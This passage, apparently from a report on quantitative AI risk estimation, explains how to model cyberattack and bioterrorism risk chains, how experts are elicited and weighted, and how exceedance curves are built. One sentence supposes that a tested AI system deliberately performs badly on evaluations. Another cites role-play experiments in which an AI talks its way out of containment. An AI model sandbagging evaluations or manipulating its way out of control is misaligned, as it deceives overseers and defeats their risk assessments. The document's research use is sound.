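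The sixth step uses Monte Carlo sampling, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each expert gives a best guess and a range for every factor. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Each run uses only one expert because some experts are more pessimistic than others about every factor. If one expert gives 0.1 for each of two factors and another gives 0.3 for each, their products are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. Picking an expert at random for each factor separately would lower the average to 0.04.

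The simulation produces a range for the expected annual loss. To draw an exceedance curve instead, an analyst would multiply the rate of successful attacks by the chance that a successful attack costs more than a given amount. If one blackout in ten cost more than $10 billion, the rate of 0.025 blackouts a year would imply a rate of 0.0025 a year for losses above that amount. Murray and colleagues mention simulating chance variation separately from uncertainty about the factors, but leave it out to keep the method simple.

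### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The cyber report models nine scenarios. It grades attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states) and divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics. The last column compares attackers who use the best AI available in October 2025 with attackers who get no benefit from AI.

| Scenario | Attacker's grade | Modelled risk with AI |
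|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Knocking services offline | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
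| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Human experts estimated AI's effect only for ransomware against small companies, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight. The language models' estimates of danger rose most for phishing, on the grounds that AI can already research victims and write personalised emails. That is plausible, but neither benchmark measures this skill, so the phishing estimate is among those least supported by test scores.

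No single factor explains the increases. AI attracts more attackers in some scenarios and improves their chances in others, but the number of attempts per attacker is never the main cause of an increase. The models also predict higher risk for a future AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the language models estimated that the AI of the time could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to solve every task probably could. One hard step can keep the probability of the whole chain low until AI gets good enough at that step.

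The two decreases are more surprising. The explanation that the language models gave is that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray and colleagues point out that part of the decrease may come from the shape of the estimates. For numbers such as the damage per attack, they calculate the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose that an attack without AI most likely costs $2 million but could cost anywhere from $1 million to $30 million, with an average of $6.5 million. If a language model then gives the same most likely cost for attacks with AI but a range of only $1 million to $3 million, the average drops to $2 million. The modelled risk would fall by more than two thirds even though the most likely cost had not changed. Murray and colleagues found that the language models often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

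They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. But narrower ranges can distort comparisons too. A company that moved money out of counter-espionage because the modelled risk fell might be reacting to an artefact of the method.

### What these models leave out

Both SaferAI papers list several simplifications, three of which are likely to make the estimates too low. The first is that the models omit routes nobody thought of. Analysts can allow for these by adding a "leak" to an OR gate, which is the chance of success by some unlisted route, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero. In the grid example, each attempt has a 0.0003 chance of success by the listed route. If each attempt also had a 0.001 chance of success by an unlisted route, the rate would rise from 0.015 to 0.065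 a year, and more than three quarters of the risk would come from unlisted routes. A leak serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row and is just as hard to estimate.

The models also simplify how the factors depend on each other by not linking the number of attackers to the chance of success. If AI makes an attack easier, more people will probably try it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful, with 90 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.0005, or not very useful, with 10 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.0001. The averages are still 50 attempts and 0.0003, but the average annual rate of successful attacks is 0.023, about 50% higher than the 0.015 found by multiplying the averages.

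An error in the test scores would be a particularly serious shared cause. If testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, every factor based on those scores will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other input once a model includes it.

The third problem is heavy-tailed losses. The experts give a range for the average damage per attack, but very rare disasters are hard to include in an average by intuition. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $10 million each and the other costs $10 billion, the average is about $110 million. An expert thinking of an ordinary attack would say $10 million, and even a generous range around that figure might miss the true average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately.

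Other omissions push the estimates up. The cyber models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Nobody knows whether these omissions outweigh the other three, and the balance probably differs by scenario. Adding up the estimates for the nine scenarios also wouldn't give a total for all cyberattacks, because each scenario covers only a narrow kind of attack.

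### A chain for bioterrorism

GovAI's report on bioterrorism, by Luca Righetti, uses a simpler model for a single danger, an epidemic that one person or a group of up to five starts deliberately. He multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with enough education and money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one
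- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it did

The first five give the annual probability. Righetti puts it at 0.15% without help from AI, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps produce attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory. With no new safeguards, his estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%.

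GovAI's summary page gives different figures, 0.1% and 0.6%, as Righetti's conclusion. In the full report, those are the median estimates of its 11 reviewers. The summary page has no date, so it is unclear which version is newer. The full report is the safer source because it shows the factors behind each figure and keeps Righetti's estimates separate from the reviewers'.

In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of people able to make such a virus by eleven, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but it multiplies the annual probability by only seven, because most of the additional people belong to groups he considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. A test of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory would measure the increase in the number of capable people, and a model is needed to estimate the resulting increase in probability.

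Righetti's central estimates appear to be medians, but the chance of a rare event next year depends on the average of the possible rates. With ranges this wide, a few high rates can raise that average far above the median. If his uncertainty roughly follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the averages are about 0.35% without AI and 2.5% with it, both more than twice his central estimates.

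### A range that is too narrow

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates that humans have a 12.8% chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. The top of that range is less than 1.3 times the bottom, compared with a factor of 70 for Righetti's range on a much narrower question. The preprint treats the small spread as a sign that the result is robust, but the spread is small because of how the calculation combines its inputs.

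The model includes six threats, each with a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. One threat, an AI system that rapidly improves itself, has a starting probability of 0.15, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45. Multiplying these gives 0.016, and adding the results for all six threats gives about 0.12. To get a range, a computer draws each of the 23 inputs 1,000 times at random from an interval around its central value.

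The simulation draws each input separately, so high values of some usually offset low values of others. The result would be 4.3% if all 23 inputs were at the bottom of their intervals and 30% if all were at the top. Those extremes are unlikely, but the inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction. Three of the threats, for example, share a barrier, techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. If these techniques work worse than expected against one threat, they will probably work worse against the others, but the simulation draws a new value each time. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities to the bottom or top of their intervals changes the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, well outside the 90% range.

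The intervals are also guesses. According to the preprint's notes, no source directly gives the figures for many of them. The preprint bases its 50–70% failure rate for containment partly on role-playing experiments in which one person pretended to be an AI system and tried to talk another into releasing it. The 90% range shows how much the answer varies if the model is right and its inputs vary independently within the chosen intervals. It doesn't account for the possibility that the intervals or the model itself are wrong.

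### How many steps to use

Analysts disagree about how far to break a risk down. Murray and colleagues see advantages in small steps because experts can estimate a specific step more easily than a whole attack, benchmarks usually test narrow skills, and a detailed model shows which step is holding attackers back and where experts disagree. For example, if one expert puts the annual risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, they may find that they agree on every step except how many people would attempt an attack.

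A long chain can make a risk look too small. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a true probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. An expert who estimates 0.7 for each step will get 2.8%, about a quarter of the true value. People are often reluctant to call a step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower their estimate. They may also forget that attackers who have completed nine difficult steps are probably skilled enough to complete the tenth. Critics sometimes call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

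Including unnecessary steps causes the same problem. Adding a useful but optional step with an 80% chance of success wrongly lowers the estimate by a fifth. Murray and colleagues leave such steps out and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. In some of the cyber models, for example, they treat "evading defences" as always successful because the probabilities of the other steps already include the chance of being caught.

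Breaking a risk down can also make it look too large. Someone who lists 20 separate routes to a disaster and gives each a 1% chance, to be safe, ends up with a total of 18%. The same person might have said 5% if asked about the disaster as a whole. So a model made mostly of AND gates tends to give an estimate that is too low, and one made mostly of OR gates tends to give one that is too high, unless it leaves out important routes.

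Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges a large step as a whole can allow for routes that nobody has listed. If she is asked whether a state's hackers could get into a network, she can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins. If the analyst asks only about deceptive emails and software flaws, her answer will leave out bribed employees. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate small steps. One may assume a slow attack that is hard to detect, and another a fast one that leaves no time for repairs. Multiplying their estimates would then assume an attack that is both slow and fast, which nobody could carry out.

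Their rule is to keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but to stop if data already exist for the whole step. If records show that 30% of attempts get into a network, the analyst should use that figure instead of building it up from guesses about emails and software flaws.

Analysts can also estimate the risk both from the chain and as a whole. Suppose the chain for the grid attack gives a 0.0003 chance of success per attempt, while specialists who consider the attack as a whole estimate 0.002. The analyst should ask the specialists how they imagine the attack succeeding rather than average the two figures, which would hide the disagreement. If they describe a route that isn't in the tree, the analyst should add it. If they describe the same four steps but expect a short-staffed operator to fail at several of them, the analyst should add that shared cause to the tree. If they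 can't describe a way for the attack to succeed that would justify the higher figure, they may need to revise their estimate.

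## Asking experts for the numbers

Analysts have no records to count for many steps in a chain of events, or for catastrophes as a whole, so they ask experts. Expert elicitation, a structured way of asking, can be a large undertaking. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Panels on AI risk have ranged from a handful of people in a two-hour online workshop to 272 people answering rounds of questionnaires.

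### From question to estimate

In most procedures, the organisers choose a panel, brief it on whatever base rates exist, and ask each expert privately for a range and then a best guess. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the organisers combine the final answers.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of expert elicitation designed for remote meetings. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used it to estimate one step of a cyberattack. They invited twenty experts on cybersecurity and AI, seven of whom answered every question. They split the panel into two groups because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion, and they separated colleagues from the same organisation.

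The experts imagined criminals who had already tricked their way into a large company, and estimated the chance that the criminals could create working malware with a language model's help. As in SaferAI's later cyber models, they assumed in turn that each of five hacking challenges was the hardest one the model could solve. The briefing gave 25% as the chance without a model, and the panel's estimate for the models of the time was 30–35%. A base rate like this gives experts a similar starting point, but it also pulls their answers towards it. If the briefing had said 10%, they would probably have given lower answers, so an error in the base rate would have affected the result.

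IDEA organisers normally ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then a best guess, because people who name a best guess first tend to give too narrow a range. For the annual chance of a severe failure, an expert might give a lowest value of 1 in 100,000, a highest of 1 in 100 and a best guess of 1 in 2,000, and add that she is 80% sure her range contains the true figure.

In the malware workshop, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each challenge and enter a probability with a short reason. They then discussed their answers for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise them. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts did not have to agree. Five minutes was not always enough to clear up the wording. After the workshop, the organisers learned that two experts had misread the question, so they dropped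 those answers.

The two groups had the same briefing, but their estimates differed by an average of about 17 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz's calculations. That gap is larger than the 5 to 10 points the panel thought the AI of the time added to the criminals' chances.

The older Delphi method replaces the conversation with written rounds. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the experts' answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to disagree with famous ones, but a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

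### Should better experts count for more?

A simple average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that tests the experts first. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for perhaps 20 quantities whose true values the organisers know. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th.

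To measure how far an expert is from this pattern, Cooke calculates

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in each interval and sᵢ is the share that did. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large through bad luck, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

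| True values in the four intervals | Result of the formula | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 7, 3 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30 | 0.000001 |

Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. An expert whose ranges miss 12 of the 20 true values gets almost no weight, whatever her reputation. Because the scores differ by large factors, one or two people often end up with most of the weight.

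In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether performance weights give better answers than equal weights. They went back to 33 studies, set the weights with most of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combined calibration with narrowness. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weights had the better calibration. That trade is risky when estimating a catastrophe, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst cases. Sometimes the choice of weights makes little difference. Lorenz and Fritz report that when experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming, the median was about the same with either method.

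Seismologists developed a third approach for nuclear sites, which the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out in guidelines in 1997. Scientists who favour a particular model of earthquakes or ground shaking defend it at workshops. A separate team questions them and builds a logic tree that should cover the whole range of technically defensible views, while reviewers monitor the process. The guidelines define four levels of effort, from a small team consulting the literature to full panels that meet repeatedly.

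| Procedure | What the experts supply | What sets the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Ranges and best guesses, before and after discussion | Usually nothing, so all count equally | Overconfident experts count as much as careful ones |
| Cooke's method | Percentiles, and answers to test questions | Test scores | Test questions may not resemble the real one |
| SSHAC | Data, models and arguments | The evaluators' judgement | Slow, costly and dependent on the evaluators |

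SSHAC suits disputes about which model is right, and IDEA suits estimating a list of specific quantities, such as one for each step of an attack. Cooke's method depends on the quality of its test questions. Organisers can easily write 20 about cybercrime, but it is much harder to find questions that show who is good at estimating a one-in-100,000 chance.

### Averages of very different answers

Suppose three experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. The arithmetic mean is

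(0.00001 + 0.001 + 0.1) / 3 = 3.4%.

The median and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) are both 0.1%. The choice of formula alone can change the estimate 34-fold.

The best way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If they hold rival theories and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right, the chance of a catastrophe next year is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, because the overall probability is the average across the theories. But if they are all roughly guessing the same quantity, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is probably closer to the truth.

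Each formula also has a weakness. The 10% answer supplies 99% of the arithmetic mean, so one careless or alarmed respondent can determine the result. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. It would have fallen to 0.005% if the most optimistic expert had said 10⁻⁹, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median resists both problems because it ignores how far away the other answers are, but this means that in a panel of 100, the 49 most worried people could all change their answers to 50% without moving it. Organisers who publish every expert's answer let readers see how much the result depends on the formula.

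### What experts expect of AI and epidemics

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. The panel estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for each of 13 capabilities that AI might have.

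Some of these capabilities raised the median expert's estimate about as much as matching a top team of virologists, which raised it from 0.3% to 1.5%. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. GovAI's chain of six factors gave figures of the same order of magnitude for a narrower kind of attack, but the two studies do not independently confirm each other, because both depend on judgements from people who read much the same evidence.

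The safeguards brought the estimated risk back down to 0.4% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and close to the baseline if it enabled only 10% of them. They included screening, protection against attempts to get around models' restrictions, and a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary. The 0.4% therefore doesn't apply if anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its restrictions.

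Most participants had expected AI to meet the virology condition, matching the top team, only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts then imply a 1.5% risk for 2028. Yet when the institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, the median answer for a slightly broader event was still 0.3%.

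The panels had different members, some of whom may not have known about o3's result. The first panel may also have treated success on the test as a sign that AI would by then be good at many other things. If so, the extra 1.2 percentage points reflected everything the experts expected to come with a high score, not the effect of the score itself.

### A trial that surprised the forecasters

The later survey also let the institute compare forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted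 how many novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives their median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. But the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The trial was also imprecise, since only about five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial is good evidence against the 40% that the virologists predicted, but it can't rule out a modest benefit from the models.

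After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters estimated the risk of an epidemic again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had overestimated the success of novices with language models about fivefold, but they didn't lower the risk as much because laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs, and the trial tested the models of mid-2025, while the forecast was for 2028. Their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with language models succeeded in a repeat of the trial, against 5% of those without, and to 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

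### Turning "by 2050" into an annual rate

Many forecasts give the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date. If P₁ is the chance by year t₁ and P₂ the chance by year t₂, the average annual rate between those years is

λ = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period as 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. These estimates imply a rate of ln(0.9965 / 0.95) / 20, or 0.24% a year, between 2030 and 2050. The table gives the medians from Hadshar and the rates they imply. The first period is about eight years, from the tournament's close in October 2022 to 2030.

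| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual rate to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

Spreading the experts' 12% evenly over 78 years would give 0.16% a year, about four times the rate that they expected before 2030.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies the same conversion to forecasts of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The specialists' annual rate is 0.18% before 2030, 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05% after that.

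The annual rate implied by a forecast can fall over time even if the forecaster doesn't expect the danger to change. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI causes catastrophes at a rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance that it never causes any. She would give a 6.3% chance of a catastrophe within 20 years and 9.7% within 70, which implies 0.33% a year for the first 20 years and 0.07% a year for the next 50. The implied rate falls because 20 years without a catastrophe would be evidence that AI is harmless.

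The AI experts' figure is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and almost six times theirs for 2100. Different expectations about the pace of AI progress explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. On the same assumption, AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which is still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

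### Why 272 experts gave much higher figures

A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced far higher numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A 10% chance in five years is about 2% a year, 50 times the rate that the tournament's AI experts implied for the period to 2030.

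The definitions could account for all of that difference. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and the survey's was 1 million. If the exceedance curve for AI harm fell fourfold with each tenfold increase in deaths, the rate at 800 million would be about 56 times lower than at 1 million. But nobody knows how steep the curve is, so this shows only that the two results are compatible.

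The survey's definition also included losses of more than $100 billion and harms such as a global collapse of democracy. Wisakanto and colleagues use $10 million per death for most of their scale. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is one-hundredth of the survey's threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

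The survey's experts gave the category of weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe, or 4.7% a year. The median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at only 0.3%. Many of the survey's experts were therefore probably thinking of expensive cyberattacks or weapons other than pathogens, unless they were much more worried than the biosecurity panel.

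The way the researchers asked and averaged may have raised the figures too. MIT FutureTech gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur", with 100 points to divide among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who has no idea of the answer and spreads the points evenly gives catastrophe 20%. The experts clearly did more than split the points evenly, since they rated the worst risks well above the middle of the scale, but people often lean towards an even split when a form offers several options. To express a chance of 1 in 10,000, an expert would have had to give catastrophe a hundredth of a point.

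Saeri and colleagues report means, while Hadshar reports medians. If 85 of 100 experts said 1% and the other 15 said 60%, the mean would be about 10% and the median 1%.

The choice of respondents probably matters as well. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Some had nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field, which they may have studied because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues mention both problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

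Readers also can't add the probabilities of the 24 risks together. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would range from 10%, if they always happened together, to 85%, if they were independent. The categories overlap heavily (an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them), and the experts did not estimate the total.

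With pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. Each expert decided what those measures would be, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

### Language models as panellists

Panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the people with language models. For SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues asked nine human experts and a set of simulated ones the same questions. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities of success but often expected AI to cause much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. They also gave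 narrower ranges than the human experts, who varied a lot in how sure they were.

Lorenz and Fritz built a similar panel from five copies of one model, each with its own persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. To check it against known answers, they had the panel predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the scores of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the underlying model, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. The predictions were much worse when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panel was using prior information about them.

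The ranges were less reliable. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware workshop with simulated experts. On average, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 5 points of one human group's, closer than the two human groups' estimates were to each other. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, the simulated panels again matched the humans on most probabilities, but matched them less well on the number of attackers and attempts. On sea-level rise, both simulated panels put the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, compared with the human experts' estimate of 120.

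One mismatch came from the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay spend an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim pays. The researchers found the mistake in the experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran the panel again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to do the same could take months.

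The biggest weakness is that five personas of the same model are less independent than five experts. Before discussion, different personas of the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and afterwards by only 0.5. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after it. When all five personas agree, an analyst learns little more than one model's estimate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models, not from the final spread.

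### Calibration on events nobody has seen

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Critics of expert elicitation object that nobody can have a track record of calibration for AI catastrophes, and that a figure like 0.3% a year is therefore just a feeling expressed as a precise number. Observation would also take too long to settle disagreements between experts. If one expert says 0.3% a year and another says 0.03%, it would take about 1,100 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

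Defenders reply that organisers can measure calibration on related questions, as Cooke does with his test quantities and the Forecasting Research Institute did with the laboratory trial. How much this helps depends on whether people who do well on those questions also know more about the catastrophe, and the trial gives some evidence. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 forecasters who had best predicted its results. The group's median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, a little lower than the whole panel's 0.3%. But most of the disagreement remained, with the middle half of the group's answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

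For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers also scored forecasters on how well they predicted other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores, only five people, gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all AI experts. If better scores go with better long-range accuracy, the lower figures deserve more weight, but Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether the scores predict accuracy decades ahead. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew from earlier discussions.

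Related questions also tend to have answers in the wrong range. Distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance takes different skills than forecasting that 12% of novices will succeed. An organiser would need about 30,000 independent forecasts of events with a stated chance of 1 in 10,000, and none of the events could occur, to check directly that such events are no more common than stated. Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark scores are ordinary percentages, so they have the same limitation.

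Testing experts on related questions can expose bad estimators. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time on familiar subjects has given no reason to trust her ranges on unfamiliar ones. Lorenz and Fritz treat failing their tests as disqualifying and passing them as only partial support for an expert's estimates.

The objection is therefore strongest against a single number for a whole catastrophe, and weaker against estimates for the early steps of a chain. An expert who estimates that staff detect 90% of intruders in a grid's control systems will soon be able to check that estimate against a record. Half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the probability of the outbreak in 2028 outside the range of 0.005% to 1%. For an event like this, a decision-maker learns more from the spread of the answers than from the median.

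## Combining the evidence into one curve

The methods described so far give an analyst separate pieces of an exceedance curve, such as a count of moderate incidents, the rate of a particular scenario, or an expert's range. This section's example combines such pieces into one curve. All of its inputs are invented, so it illustrates the method and is not evidence of how risky AI is.

### An illustrative curve

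Suppose an analyst wants a curve for financial losses from failures of AI agents worldwide. She knows of eight incidents in four years that cost at least $10 million each, a rate of 2 a year. To extend the curve to larger losses, she needs a severity distribution, which gives the chance that an incident costs more than a given amount once it has happened. She assumes that it follows a power law, so that the annual rate of losses of at least x is

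λ(x) = 2 × (x / $10 million)^(−α).

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. (It equals 1/ξ in the notation of extreme value theory.) If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 0.6, they are four times as rare, and if it is 1.5, 32 times as rare.

Eight incidents are too few to determine α, so the analyst uses all three values and gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. For losses of at least $10 billion, which is 1,000 times her starting level, the weighted mean is

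0.2 × 0.032 + 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.00006 = 0.0074 a year,

or once in about 136 years. The table repeats the calculation at other levels.

| Loss of at least (illustrative) | Annual rate if α = 0.6 | Annual rate if α = 1.0 | Annual rate if α = 1.5 | Weighted mean | Share of mean from α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| $100 million | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.22 | 46% |
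| $1 billion | 0.13 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.036 | 70% |
| $10 billion | 0.032 | 0.0020 | 0.00006 | 0.0074 | 86% |
| $100 billion | 0.0080 | 0.00020 | 0.000002 | 0.0017 | 94% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0020 | 0.00002 | 0.00000006 | 0.00041 | 98% |

This is a small logic tree with one node, the exponent, and three branches, each of which produces its own exceedance curve. A fuller tree would have a second node for the number of incidents a year. If that node also had three branches, the tree would have nine final branches, and if the two choices were independent, the weight of each final branch would be the product of the two weights along it. But the second node would matter less, because doubling the number of incidents doubles the rate of losses at every size, whereas going from the lightest tail to the heaviest multiplies the rate of $10 billion losses by 500.

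### Mean and median curves

The three branches give the same rate at $10 million. Above that they diverge, and the median is the rate from the middle branch. The mean is almost four times the median at $10 billion and about 20 times the median at $1 trillion. At $1 trillion the branches with lighter tails contribute almost nothing to the mean, so it is roughly a fifth of the rate from the branch with the heaviest tail. Any branch with a heavier tail than the others will eventually dominate the mean, however small its weight.

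The mean therefore depends heavily on a weight that nobody can measure. If the analyst moved half of the heaviest tail's weight to the middle branch, the mean rate of $10 billion losses would fall from 0.0074 to 0.0044, while the median wouldn't change. Earthquake hazard estimates have the same problem. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which show results from an American seismic model, come with a warning that outlier branches can dominate the average. They include a map of the percentile at which the mean falls in each place, so users can see where this has happened.

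Seismologists disagree about which curve to use. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that a decision-maker who needs a single curve should always use the mean, which fits cost-benefit analysis and existing safety goals. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, object to treating the mean as the true hazard and prefer to report the whole distribution of results.

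They explain their objection with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then picks one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. If someone instead picks one coin at the start and keeps tossing it, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. A logic tree is like the second case, because at most one exponent is right, and it stays right from year to year.

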